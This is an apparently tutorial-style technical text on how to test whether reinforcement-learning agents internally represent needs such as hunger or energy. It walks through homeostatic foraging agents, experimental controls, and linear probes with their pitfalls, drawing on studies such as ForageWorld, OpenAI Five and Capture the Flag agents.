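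If the set point is fixed, the difference between the energy level and the set point is just the level minus a constant, so a linear probe that can read one can read the other equally well. An experimenter can separate them by changing the set point between episodes and showing it to the agent. For example, a forager with an energy of 6 is 2 below a set point of 8 and 1 above a set point of 5. An internal variable that stays the same in both cases represents the level, while one that changes is a better candidate for a need.

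### A small agent with an energy level

Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, trained an agent simple enough to follow by hand. It has one energy level with a set point of 0, and it dies if the level reaches 1 or −1. At each step it either rests or pulls one of three arms. One arm delivers food with probability 0.9, and the food has a 1% chance of moving at each step. Energy falls by 0.05 every step and rises by 0.12 with each serving of food. The drive is the square of the energy level, and the reward is 100 times the reduction in drive, with a small penalty for any action other than resting.

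Suppose the energy level is −0.5 and the agent gets food. Its new level is −0.5 − 0.05 + 0.12 = −0.43, and before the penalty its reward is

100 × [(−0.5)² − (−0.43)²] = 100 × (0.25 − 0.1849) = 6.51

If the agent pulls the wrong arm, its energy falls to −0.55 and the reward is −5.25. At an energy level of +0.1, eating would give a reward of −1.89 and resting +0.75. The agent should therefore pull when its energy is low and rest when it is high, and the right arm depends on where the food is now. Without food, an agent starting at 0 would die in 20 steps.

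Yoshida's network was recurrent and received the agent's energy level and previous action. It learned to follow the food from arm to arm and keep its energy under control. A comparison agent received only the energy level and survived for long only when the food stayed in one place. It could detect from a rise in energy that its last pull had succeeded, but it had no record of which arm it had pulled.

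The comparison agent had a perfect gauge and the same homeostatic reward, and it still starved. Poor survival is therefore weak evidence that an agent lacks a need, since the agent may have the need but lack other information required to satisfy it. The successful agent suits a first test of steering. If its energy variable works as a need, lowering it should make the agent pull more often, and the agent should switch arms when the food moves. With only one resource, though, the experiment couldn't distinguish hunger from a general readiness to act.

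### Needs supplied as an input

Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Networks With Motivation*, gave a network its needs directly, as a list of numbers μ with one entry for each resource. The same numbers determine the reward:

reward = μ₁r₁ + μ₂r₂ + …

where rᵢ is the amount of resource i that the agent receives. A serving of food is worth 9 when the entry for food is 9, and nothing when that entry is 0. Because μ is also an input, the network can act differently on the same square as its needs change, without any change in its weights.

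Their test environment was a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms, one each for water, food, sleep and play. Each need grew by one per step up to a cap, and fell to zero when the agent received the matching resource. Staying in one room earns an average of 1/2 per step, because the need alternates between 0 and 1. Stepping back and forth between two rooms earns 1. If the cap is high enough, a 12-step loop through all four rooms earns an average of 10/3, because the agent spends three steps in each room and earns 9, 0 and 1 there.

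Shuvaev and colleagues trained 41 feedforward networks with caps from 1 to 100. The networks learned the loop when the cap was high and the two-room strategy when it was low. They then trained 41 more with the same rewards but with zeros in place of the needs. Only one of these learned the loop, and 13 did worse than an agent moving at random. A strategy that depends on growing needs was very hard to learn for an agent that had no memory and couldn't observe its needs.

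The one exception was a network that had no information about its needs. It visited water, food, sleep and play in a loop, which it could follow with a fixed rule about which way to step from each square. To an observer, it would look as if the agent were attending to each need as it became pressing. An environment in which a regular route satisfies every need is therefore a poor place to look for need states. Resources should run down or move unpredictably enough that no regular route works.

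Shuvaev and colleagues also trained a single network on caps from 1 to 10, with the cap as an input, and then tested it with a cap of 15. The network still went round the four rooms but waited two steps in one of them, which raised its average reward from 3.33 to 3.36. This is a small example of a network responding sensibly to a strength of need outside its training range.

In another task, the list of needs specified which 3 of 10 cities the agent still had to visit, and the agent took the shortest route in 82% of tests. These "needs" amount to instructions, and Shuvaev and colleagues trained a second network to supply them. Such an input can control what an agent pursues without coming from anything like a bodily shortage, so finding such a variable in an unfamiliar agent would not show where it came from.

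The recurrent version was based on a different task, in which mice heard tones that predicted water, a puff of air or nothing. Water and air puffs came in separate blocks of trials. The network received the cue and a number that was +1 in reward blocks and −1 in punishment blocks, and it learned to predict the value of the upcoming outcome. The preprint *Neural Networks with Motivation* (Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier version with 40 recurrent units, which had to bridge a five-step gap between cue and outcome.

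Two groups of units emerged, one more active in reward blocks and the other in punishment blocks. Units excited others in their own group and inhibited those in the opposite group, an arrangement that can hold an expectation in memory until the outcome arrives. Shuvaev and colleagues found similar opposed groups among 149 neurons they recorded in the mouse ventral pallidum, a brain region involved in motivation.

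The groups distinguished reward from punishment, not hunger from thirst, and the network predicted value without choosing actions. Networks trained without the motivation input also developed two opposed groups, and the only difference was that their baseline activity did not vary between the two kinds of block. The grouping may therefore come from having to remember good and bad expectations, whether or not the network has information about a need.

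### Agents with a known answer

An agent like the one in the four rooms can serve as a *positive control*, a case in which the researcher expects the test to succeed. Raising the entry for food should send the agent to the food room from anywhere on the grid. If a steering method fails on this agent, its failure to find hunger in a less familiar agent is little evidence that the agent lacks it.

Including a need in the reward or the input does not guarantee that deeper layers will represent it as a single variable. Training might still produce a separate connection for each square. As a stronger control, the designer can route the gauge through a single unit before it reaches anything else, then check whether the method finds the need there. For comparison, the designer can build the rival network described earlier, which handles each situation separately, by giving open ground, walls and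 doors their own subnetworks and copies of the gauge. If the method reports a need in both agents, it can't tell a need from a collection of rules.

For a *negative control*, the forager could have an extra gauge that never affects its reward or survival. The gauge should look like the real one, falling gradually and jumping up now and then. The simplest way to do this is to replay the energy readings from another forager's episode, which are realistic but unrelated to this forager's actions. A probe will probably decode the extra gauge quite well, since it is part of the input, but altering the corresponding activations should not change what the forager pursues. If it does, the alteration may be disturbing the network in some general way.

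A second version would let the forager raise the useless gauge by collecting tokens. This would test whether the method misclassifies any number the forager can control as a need. The tokens must not appear near food, or the forager will have a good reason to look for them.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) has a similar setup, in which an agent can observe its partner's internal state as well as its own. The partner's hunger would serve as a useless gauge if it affected neither the agent's own reward nor the available food. If the two share food, a hungry partner is also a competitor, so its gauge would be useful to the agent.

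### Situations to hold back from training

A fair test, as noted earlier, combines familiar elements in new ways, and the experimenter can guarantee this by choosing the training situations. Suppose training varies the obstacle (none, a wall or a door), the resource behind it (food or water) and the forager's energy (low or high). Of the 12 combinations, the experimenter can leave out food behind a door at low energy and train on the other 11. The forager still encounters doors in front of food at high energy, and both doors in front of water and walls in front of food at low energy. Every pair of elements is therefore familiar, but the combination of all three is new, so a network that learned a separate rule for each training combination would have no rule for it.

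Keeping the combination out of training takes some care, because energy falls during an episode. If the environment opened every door to food whenever energy fell below 4, the forager might learn that doors open when it is hungry. Short episodes that start at fixed energy levels avoid this.

### ForageWorld

Simmons-Edler and colleagues combined visible gauges, several needs and a recurrent network in ForageWorld, which they built on the survival game Craftax. Each episode starts in the middle of a new, randomly generated arena. Cows wander out from fixed points and become scarce where the agent eats them, while lakes never run dry. Starvation and extreme thirst reduce health. Sleep restores energy, but the agent can't move while asleep and can sleep only when its energy is below half. The episode ends when health reaches 0 or after 100,000 steps.

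The agent receives its health, food, drink and energy levels along with the squares around it. This information goes through one feedforward layer and then a recurrent layer of 512 units, from which the network computes the action probabilities and a value estimate. Each agent trained for 3 billion steps.

If no level is exactly 5, the reward formula given earlier has five possible results:

| Levels below 5 | Reward per step |
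|---|---|
| None | +0.5 |
| One | +0.3 |
| Two | +0.1 |
| Three | −0.1 |
| Four | −0.3 |

Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the reward is positive only when all four levels are above the threshold. But their formula gives a positive reward even with two levels below it, so an agent that is hungry and thirsty but healthy and rested still earns 0.1 per step. The formula also gives the same reward for a food level of 4 as for a level of 1. The agent has reason to treat a level of 1 as more urgent only because it is closer to losing health. If this agent's hunger comes in degrees, they must come from learning about the future, since the immediate reward changes only when a level crosses the threshold.

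Trained agents ate on 1.1% of steps, drank on 3.4% and slept on 26.2%. In a new arena, they made widening loops from the starting point, then later moved more directly between food patches they had found. Agents with a feedforward network instead of a recurrent one got stuck in small loops and died much sooner, probably because they needed to remember places. They didn't need to remember levels, which were always visible.

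Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a regression to 7,978 decisions in which five agents chose between patches. Agents strongly preferred patches they had visited recently (coefficient −0.60) and those where they had seen more cows (+0.53). The other effects were much weaker. Agents slightly avoided patches where they had met more predators (−0.09) or eaten more often (−0.08), and slightly favored those where they had predicted their own position less accurately (+0.09). Nearby water had no detectable effect. One figure caption describes a mild preference for patches where agents had spent longer, but the coefficient of −0.06 indicates slight avoidance.

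In a 2026 blog post, Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that agents use this information to select patches "when hungry". The regression doesn't test that, because it includes no term for the agent's current food level. It also samples each decision 50 steps before the agent ate at a patch, so every decision in the data led to a meal. Adding a term for food level and letting it change the effects of cows and predators would show whether a hungrier agent accepts more danger for a better meal.

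Some evidence suggests that hunger affected how the agents moved. Simmons-Edler and colleagues sorted movement into short-, mid- and long-range modes and found that food level was among the main predictors of switches between them. Since the agents could see their food level, a direct link from that input to their movements would be enough to produce this result.

Their work on the network's internals concerned position. They fitted linear models to predict position from the hidden state over the first 75% of each episode and tested them on the rest. The models succeeded only for agents that were also trained to predict position. Agents without this extra training also did worse in large arenas, though not in small ones.

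A designer could train the forager to report its energy level as well as to survive, and a probe would then almost certainly find energy in its hidden state. This agent would be useful for testing the probe, but it would provide no evidence that training for survival alone produces a representation of energy.

Neither the main study nor its appendix reports any attempt to decode hunger, thirst or fatigue from the hidden state, or to alter the activations and observe the effect on eating. The data for decoding already exist, because at every step Simmons-Edler and colleagues recorded the hidden state, the four levels and the timers that count toward the next loss of a point of food, drink or energy. The food and drink timers are more interesting targets for a probe than the levels, because the agent observes the levels but, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe it, not these timers. An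 agent with a food level of 6 might lose its next point in one step or in many, and it could work out which only from memory.

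## Reading a resource level out of the network

One procedure would work for reading any resource level from the hidden state, including ForageWorld's food timer. It is easiest to follow with the example forager, assuming the forager has a recurrent network and no energy gauge.

### Recording and dividing the data

The experimenter records many episodes of the forager's play, saving the observation, the action, the true energy level and the activations of every layer at each step. Some networks compute for several rounds before acting, so the experimenter also has to choose which round's activations to use. Bush and colleagues probed a Sokoban agent that computes for three rounds per step, and used the activations after the third.

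A competent forager is harder to study because it eats on time. If its energy rarely drops below 6, the recordings will contain few of the low levels that matter most for hunger. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), which tests whether agents represent the hidden state of a task, points out that the results of a probe fitted to an agent's own play reflect both how well the network tracks the state and how few states the agent visits. It therefore fits a second probe to random play. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) used a milder remedy, making trained agents act at random on about one step in five. The forager's designer could also start episodes at random energy levels, which would cover more energy levels without interfering with the agent's choices.

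Next, the experimenter fits the probe on some episodes and tests it on the rest. Dividing whole episodes rather than individual steps is important because the forager's energy changes only once every ten steps unless it eats. If the steps were divided at random, almost every test step would have near-copies among the steps used for fitting. A probe could then score well by learning that the forager's energy was 6 near a particular clump of trees, without reading energy from the network, and it would fail in a new episode with a different layout.

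### Fitting the probe

For a quantity with many levels, a common choice is *ridge regression*, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights. If eₜ is the true energy at step t and hₜ the list of activations, ridge regression finds the weights w and constant b that make this total as small as possible:

Σₜ (eₜ − w·hₜ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The first part adds up the squared errors. The second part, the penalty, is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by a number λ that the experimenter chooses. Without the penalty, a probe on hundreds of activations can fit accidental patterns in the recordings, often with large weights that nearly cancel out.

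If an activation recorded at three moments differs from its average by −1, 0 and 1, and the energy differs from its average by −2, 0 and 2, a weight of 2 fits perfectly. With the penalty, the best weight is 4/(2 + λ), so λ = 2 halves the weight to 1. If the same pattern repeats over 3,000 moments, the best weight becomes 4,000/(2,000 + λ), and λ = 2 barely changes it. The penalty therefore matters most when there are few data for each weight.

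The experimenter can try several values of λ on part of the fitting data, again divided by episode, and keep the one that predicts best. The experimenter should not use the test episodes to make this choice. Rescaling each unit's activations to the same spread beforehand also helps, because a unit with small activations would otherwise need a large weight and incur a larger penalty.

For yes-or-no quantities, such as whether the forager is carrying a key, the usual probe is *logistic regression*. It turns the weighted sum into a probability:

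p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

A weighted sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88. If the forager carries a key on only 5% of steps, a probe can make few errors by nearly always predicting "no". Balanced logistic regression here counts each "yes" step 19 times as much as a "no" step.

### Scoring it

*R-squared*, or R², is the share of the variation in the true levels that the probe's readings account for:

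R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average level)

Suppose the forager's true energy at four test moments is 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the probe predicts 3, 4, 6 and 7. The squared errors add up to 2 and the squared differences from the average of 5 add up to 20, so R² is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. A probe that scores 0 does no better than always guessing the average, and one with a negative score does worse.

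Probes often score low on information that the agent has to infer. *SkyNet* (2026) describes probes on three representations in a card-playing system. Only one gave a positive R² for both the total of the player's own hidden cards (0.076) and the total of the opponent's (0.168). The network behind that representation was trained with extra objectives, as were the ForageWorld agents whose position could be decoded.

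R² also depends on how much the level varies. A probe with an average squared error of 1 has an R² of 0.88 if the forager spends equal time at each energy level from 0 to 9, but only 0.2 if it spends equal time at each level from 6 to 9 and none at lower levels. Reporting the typical error in units of energy alongside R² helps readers avoid mistaking a forager that stays well fed for one whose network represents its energy poorly.

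For yes-or-no quantities, the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC) is the probability that the probe gives a higher reading to a randomly chosen "yes" moment than to a randomly chosen "no" moment. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. Plain accuracy is easier to misread, because a probe that always answers "no" is 80% accurate if the true answer is "no" 80% of the time. *When Does Reward Teach State?* corrects for this by dividing the probe's improvement in accuracy over always giving the most common answer by the largest possible improvement. A probe with 90% accuracy here scores 0.5 because it closes half the gap between 80% and 100%.

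### Where and when the information appears

The experimenter repeats the procedure for each layer to find where in the network the resource level can be read. In a forager without an energy gauge, energy should be hard to read before the recurrent layer and easier from there on. If an earlier layer already gives a good reading, the scenery the agent sees is probably correlated with its energy level.

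The experimenter can also probe copies of the network saved at different stages of training, including one with its random starting weights, or pair the activations at one moment with the energy level some steps earlier or later. Pairing across time needs care when the quantity changes slowly, because a probe that can read the forager's present energy can predict its energy ten steps later by subtracting 1, and will be wrong only if the forager eats. Probing for whether the forager will eat in those ten steps is more informative.

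*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) applies most of this procedure to agents that played Capture the Flag in a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag home. A player who tags an opponent sends them back to base, and if the opponent was carrying a flag, it drops and becomes "stray". The agents received only the screen image and the game points, and their recurrent networks had a fast part and a slow part.

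The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game and asked each about five moments, from 20 frames before the present to 20 frames after, which made 200 features. They fitted balanced logistic regressions to 4.5 million game situations. They divided the episodes into three groups and used each once as the test set. The agents were not trained to answer the questions.

One of the questions was "Do I have the flag?", which concerns an inventory with room for one item. The screen shows the flag's status, so decoding the answer accurately from the hidden state would not show that the agent keeps track of it internally. In the best-known result, the feature "both flags are stray" had an AUC of 91% for the full agent and 70% for a baseline trained by self-play. Both agents saw the same kind of screen, so the gap must come from what their networks did with it. But the agents differed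 in memory, rewards and training opponents, and the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered. The time shifts also add less than one might expect, because 20 frames is at most 1.3 seconds and a flag can lie on the ground for longer.

Probing at successive stages showed that features of the agent's own base became readable first, followed by the opponent's base and picking up the flag. Information about tagging and the teammate's situation became readable later. Jaderberg and colleagues note that the flag information was more immediately useful. A similar study of the forager could check whether energy becomes readable before or after the forager starts eating on time. If the forager ate well for a long period before any probe could read its energy, its early success probably depended on something else.

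### Looking for a single unit

The Capture the Flag study also looked for single units that encoded a feature. The researchers used a decision tree with one split, which finds the unit and threshold that best separate "yes" from "no". They applied it to 100 episodes and called a unit selective if this rule was more than 97% accurate. They found four such units in the full agent and two in a self-play agent.

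After 45,000 games, the network already contained information about whether the agent's teammate held the flag, but it was spread over many units. By about 200,000 games, a single unit was active when the teammate held the flag. A linear probe would have found the information at both stages, but a search for single units alone would have missed it at the earlier stage.

For rare events, the 97% threshold is less strict than it sounds. If the teammate held the flag on 4% of steps, a rule that always answered "no" would be 96% accurate. AUC would be a better measure for the forager too, and testing the chosen unit on new episodes would help, since the best of several hundred units will look good partly by luck.

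A single unit is convenient because an experimenter can trace what affects it. Jaderberg and colleagues measured which parts of the screen most influenced a unit that signaled whether an opponent held a flag. In one sequence, the unit was most sensitive first to the opponent carrying the flag, then to both opponents, and then, once the carrier had been tagged and the flag was back in place, to the status display. Several kinds of evidence therefore affected a single unit's activation, which is the "fan in" that Anderson and Adolphs expect of an internal state.

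### Gold, deaths and attacks in OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base and collect gold to buy equipment. OpenAI Five, which defeated the world champions in April 2019, controlled its five characters with copies of one recurrent network. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) lists in an appendix what each copy observed, including its teammates' gold and the recent health of every visible character. Reading current health or gold from the hidden state would therefore show little.

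*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) used small nonlinear networks as probes to predict what would happen later in the game from the hidden state. The targets included future gold, a character's wealth rank within its team, upcoming kills and deaths, the places a character would reach, and the buildings either side would destroy.

For an event such as the fall of a tower, the correct answer was 1 just before it happened and a little lower at each earlier step:

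yₜ = max(γ·yₜ₊₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is 1 if the event is about to occur and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. The agent took 7.5 steps per second, so the correct answer was about 0.78 at 30 seconds before the event, 0.61 at 60 seconds and 0.47 at 90 seconds. For rewards such as gold, the rule was a discounted sum, as in a value function. Training used 34-second pieces of games, and these pieces often ended before the event. The probe's prediction at the end of the piece then replaced the missing answer.

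The probes could predict objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In the first game against the champions, they predicted that the team would attack the towers in the middle of the map in 55 seconds. Raiman and colleagues tested the predictions on 1,000 games of self-play and plotted the scores over the course of training. Predictions of the team's own objectives were best around version 10,000 of the network, while predictions of the enemy's objectives kept improving until the last version, 56,000.

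Training adjusted the recurrent network over stretches of only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds, yet the hidden state evidently held information useful for predicting events much further off. It is less certain that the hidden state contained a plan. A spectator who saw a team with a strong lead walking toward a tower could predict from the scene alone that it would probably attack. Raiman and colleagues compared probes from different stages of training, but did not compare them with a probe given the raw observation. That comparison is more important for nonlinear probes, because they can compute part of the answer themselves.

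The predictions of death have the same problem. They rose when enemies closed in on a character and fell as it escaped, which looks somewhat like fear. But low health and nearby enemies were both in the observation, so a probe could have combined them to predict death even if the agent did not.

Berner and colleagues predicted the probability of winning, each character's final rank by total resources collected, and which enemy buildings each character would soon help destroy. Two details affect how to interpret the results. The win prediction was a small part of the agent's training signal, which pushed the network slightly toward making the probability of winning readable. A script used the rank prediction to choose which characters should buy shared items, so this prediction affected play but not the network's weights.

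### Information that training makes harder to read

An agent may also make information in its observation less accessible. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, trained teams of two simulated humanoids and compared logistic regressions on the recurrent state with logistic regressions on the raw observation. To make the comparison fair, they gave the observation probes five consecutive observations, from which the probes could estimate speeds.

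Most features were easier to read from the recurrent state than from the observation, including which teammate was closest to the ball and whether the agent was shooting. It was about equally easy to tell from either one whether the agent itself was on the ground, but easier to tell from the observation whether its teammate had fallen. Liu and colleagues suggest that the teammate's fall may matter less to the agent's behavior.

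Whether a player is lying on the ground matters a great deal because it then has to get up, and one unit in the network clearly tracked this. Probing the recurrent state was no better than probing the observation, because the observation already contained the information. The same would be true of energy if the observation included an exact energy gauge.

Liu and colleagues also tried a nonlinear probe on four features and found no significant advantage over the linear one. Shooting came closest, with a p-value of 0.09. For these features, a linear probe seems to have recovered most of the available information. Agents whose recurrent states allowed better predictions of future events also tended to win more, both within one population and across populations trained in different ways. This may be because better players need better forecasts, or because their games are more predictable.

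The Atari benchmark of Anand and colleagues includes a true resource level, the oxygen meter in Seaquest, whose submarine must surface before its air runs out. An Atari 2600 game keeps its state in 128 bytes of memory, and the benchmark labels the bytes that hold quantities such as positions, scores, lives and the room number in 22 games. Anyone can use these labels to probe a network without building a new environment.

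The benchmark mainly compares ways of learning from images without rewards, but an appendix also probes agents trained by reinforcement learning. The score is *F1*, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

| Source of the probe's input | Mean F1, Seaquest | Mean F1, all 22 games |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guesses the commonest value) | 0.29 | 0.11 |
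| Network with random weights | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Trained agent | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The trained agent did better than the random network in only one game, Tennis. A random network scrambles the picture but keeps much of its detail, whereas training for reward probably preserves mainly the details that help the agent score. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent earned no reward, its F1 was 0.07, compared with 0.68 for the random network. Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the Seaquest result is an average over all the game's variables, so it is weak evidence about oxygen in particular. Still, training for reward does not necessarily make everything on the screen easier to read from the network.

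If an agent's training includes matching earlier frames to later ones, its food level may be easy to read for reasons that have nothing to do with eating. In Boxing, the screen shows a clock running down. Probes of one network trained this way, without rewards, gave an F1 of 0.79 for the clock but at most 0.19 for the boxers' positions. The clock made matching easy, so the network could do it without representing much else. A food gauge that falls steadily would help with matching in the same way.

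*Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested whether scores on this benchmark predict how well a network will later play. Over four games, including Seaquest, the correlation was 0.53, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). The correlation was higher, at 0.78, for probes that predicted reward. This fits the idea that good play depends more on representing the variables connected to reward than on representing everything on the screen, but the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

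### Activity that builds up before a decision

The probes described so far each read a quantity at a single moment. *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022) instead followed the activity of recurrent units over time. Its agents moved between two patches that gave less reward the longer an agent stayed. Entering one patch restored the other, so the agent had to decide when switching was worth the walk. Each patch faded from white to black as its reward ran down, so the agents could see how depleted it was. The agents had no bodily needs of their own.

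Under the *marginal value theorem*, a standard result in ecology, a forager should leave a patch when the patch's reward rate drops below the average for the environment. The agents stayed about 16 steps too long by this rule. Correcting for the discount factor, which makes a distant fresh patch less attractive, reduced the average difference to under one step.

The researchers then examined one agent's recurrent units. They sorted the agent's visits into four groups by how soon it left, and found units whose activity climbed faster on visits that ended early. Recordings from the cingulate cortex of foraging monkeys show a similar pattern. One explanation is *evidence accumulation*, in which a quantity builds up to a threshold that triggers the decision, so a steeper climb means an earlier exit.

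The reward and color of a fresh patch changed in the same way on every visit, so they could not explain why the agent sometimes left early, though differences in its position or view might. In the unit chosen as an example, the relationship was significant for 19 steps in a row, but activity at neighboring steps is similar, so this is much weaker evidence than 19 independent results would be. A component that combined activity from the whole layer and accounted for about 14% of its variability showed much the same pattern.

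The resemblance to monkeys was only partial. Both monkeys and agents stayed longer when the patches were further apart. The activity then had further to climb in both, but it climbed more slowly only in monkeys. The paper acknowledges that neither animals nor agents necessarily use evidence accumulation, since other mechanisms could produce similar activity.

An experimenter could look for the same pattern in the example forager by checking whether some activity rises as its energy falls and peaks when it sets off for food. That activity might represent growing hunger, or it might be a general signal that the forager is about to leave. Comparing departures for food with departures for water would help tell these apart.

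### Inventory in a Minecraft agent

VPT is a much larger agent, with 250 million parameters. It learned from 70,000 hours of human Minecraft videos, then learned to craft a diamond pickaxe through reinforcement learning. This task involves collecting wood, stone, iron and finally diamonds, and VPT succeeds in about 2% of episodes. Its network is a transformer, which gives each recent frame a weight, called *attention*, instead of keeping a hidden state of the kind described so far. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) used these weights to find which frames the agent relied on.

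A successful attempt takes 3 to 10 minutes, but the agent can look back only 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. At any moment, it attended mostly to the last three or four frames and to a few earlier key frames, such as those showing a block breaking or the message that appears when the player makes a stone pickaxe. Jucys and colleagues suggest that the recent frames show what the agent is doing, and speculate that the key frames help it recognize which stage of the task it has reached.

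One row of inventory items is always visible at the bottom of the screen, and the rest appear only when the player opens a menu. The agent coped well when items were in other slots, even those visible only in the menu, which suggests that it didn't rely on seeing a particular tool in a particular place.

Jucys and colleagues also gave the agent enough logs to build a crafting table at the start of an episode, when it would normally chop down a tree. On the first try, it opened the menu, picked up the logs, dropped them and went to find a tree. This took more than 500 further episodes to happen again. In most of those episodes, the agent used the logs and carried on with the task, so its behavior depended on what it had and not only on a fixed routine. The first result also shows why one or two attempts are too few to judge an agent whose actions involve randomness.

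Attention weights show which frames the network draws on, but not what it extracts from them. A probe could test whether the activations encode the number of logs in the hidden part of the inventory. This test would be most informative more than 6.4 seconds after the menu last closed, when the agent can no longer attend to frames that show the menu. An accurate prediction would then have to rely on other clues, such as the visible tools or the agent's recent actions.

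## Ruling out false positives from the probe

A probe might predict how many logs the Minecraft agent is carrying from the tools on the screen, even if the agent doesn't track the number. Most quantities can be inferred from visible clues like this, most obviously when a gauge displays them.

Suppose the example forager's observation includes its energy, e, and its distance from water, x. The first layer of its network has random weights and computes two activations, a = 2e + x and b = e − x. The energy level always equals (a + b)/3, although neither activation encodes it alone. If e is 6 and x is 3, the activations are 15 and 3, and their sum divided by 3 is 6. A linear probe would learn to give each activation a weight of 1/3 and reach an R² of 1, although the network has learned nothing. A real layer mixes many more inputs, but it often has enough units for a weighted sum to separate them.

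### Comparing with the raw observation

The observation baseline catches this case, because a probe on the raw gauge would also score 1. The Sokoban agent of Bush and colleagues clearly passes this check. The probes predicted the side from which the agent would next step onto a given square, or "never" if it would not. A probe on the last layer's activations for that square had an F1 of about 0.8 for each of the four directions, while a probe on the raw observation of the same square scored 0 for three directions and 0.23 for the fourth. The observation probe still scored 0.90 for "never", because the agent never returns to most squares and the probe gave that answer almost every time. When both probes also received the eight surrounding squares, the observation probe's score rose to about 0.35 and the activation probe's to about 0.87, so the baseline's limited context did not fully explain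 the gap.

A researcher tried to change the goals of an agent in Craftax, the survival game on which ForageWorld is built, and got the opposite result. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for 1 billion steps on symbolic descriptions of its surroundings. Craftax rewards achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones. For example, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. If the agent represented its current subgoal in its activations, changing that representation might make it pursue a different subgoal.

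The researcher trained linear probes to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft and the next square it would interact with. The probes were highly accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation, since the agent's surroundings and inventory usually make the best next move clear. Steering with the probes' vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals, although steering does redirect some other agents, including one that solves mazes. The researcher concluded that the agent does not represent these goals explicitly in its activations.

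Two probes can be equally accurate while using different information, so equal scores alone don't show that the hidden state only repeats the gauge. Suppose the forager spends equal time at each energy level from 0 to 8. Its gauge shows only whether energy is low (0–2), medium (3–5) or high (6–8), and its hidden state encodes only the position within that band. A probe on either source alone would name the exact level a third of the time, so the hidden-state probe would show no gain over the gauge baseline. A probe on both sources could name the level correctly every time.

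Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed measuring the gain this way instead:

gain = score(observation and activations together) − score(observation alone)

In the example, the gain is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. When Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to language models, they found that part-of-speech information missing from the input layer lasts much deeper into the network than the ordinary comparison had suggested. For the Craftax agent, the same calculation would show whether its activations add any information about goals. The failed steering is separate evidence against goal representations, but only those that lie along the probes' directions.

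### Comparing with an untrained network

As noted earlier, a recurrent network can hold a trace of the last meal without any training of its recurrent weights. *Neural mechanisms of flexible perceptual inference* models the memory of an untrained recurrent network as a leaky average of its inputs:

zₜ = αzₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)xₜ

Here xₜ is the current input, zₜ is the memory trace, and α sets how slowly the trace fades. This model accounted for 99% of the variance in random networks but only 74% in fully trained ones. If the forager's input marks each meal and α is 0.95, after 40 steps the mark has shrunk to 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, of its original size. A probe can compensate with a large weight, so it could estimate the time since the last meal, and roughly the energy level, from an untrained network.

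Single units can produce false positives in the same way. Neuroscientists call a cell a "time cell" if it fires at a particular moment within an interval. In *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Lin, Huang and Richards (2023) applied the usual criteria to recurrent agents and found that almost every unit met them before any training.

Researchers can check for false positives by fitting the same probe to a network with random weights. That network should receive the trained forager's observations rather than act for itself, because an untrained forager would soon starve and the two probes would be fitted to different energy levels. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) used this control. Its agents had to reach a given point in an unfamiliar simulated house, sensing only their own movement, and succeeded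 95% of the time. A decoder then predicted the floor plan near the agent's path from the agent's final hidden state. The generated plans overlapped with the true plan by 32.5% on average, against 12.5% for an untrained network that the experimenters moved along the same paths.

They also copied the final memory into a second agent at the same starting point. That agent's routes were 85% as efficient as the shortest path, compared with 63% for the first agent. Memories from the untrained network helped no more than blank ones.

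Wijmans and colleagues used a weaker comparison for another result. A linear classifier could tell with 98% accuracy from the agent's memory whether its last action had caused a collision, and they compared this with the 50% expected from guessing. A collision shows up as a forward move that changes the agent's position less than usual, so an untrained network with a fading trace of the previous position might also do quite well.

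Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of maps in agents that also had a depth camera. They suspect that maps emerge only when the task has no easier solution. A visible gauge gives a forager an easier solution, so training with one may remove the reason to keep an internal estimate.

### Random labels

A powerful probe can also learn the task by itself. To measure this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gives each word in a vocabulary a random part-of-speech label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by recognizing the word and memorizing its label. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

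| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

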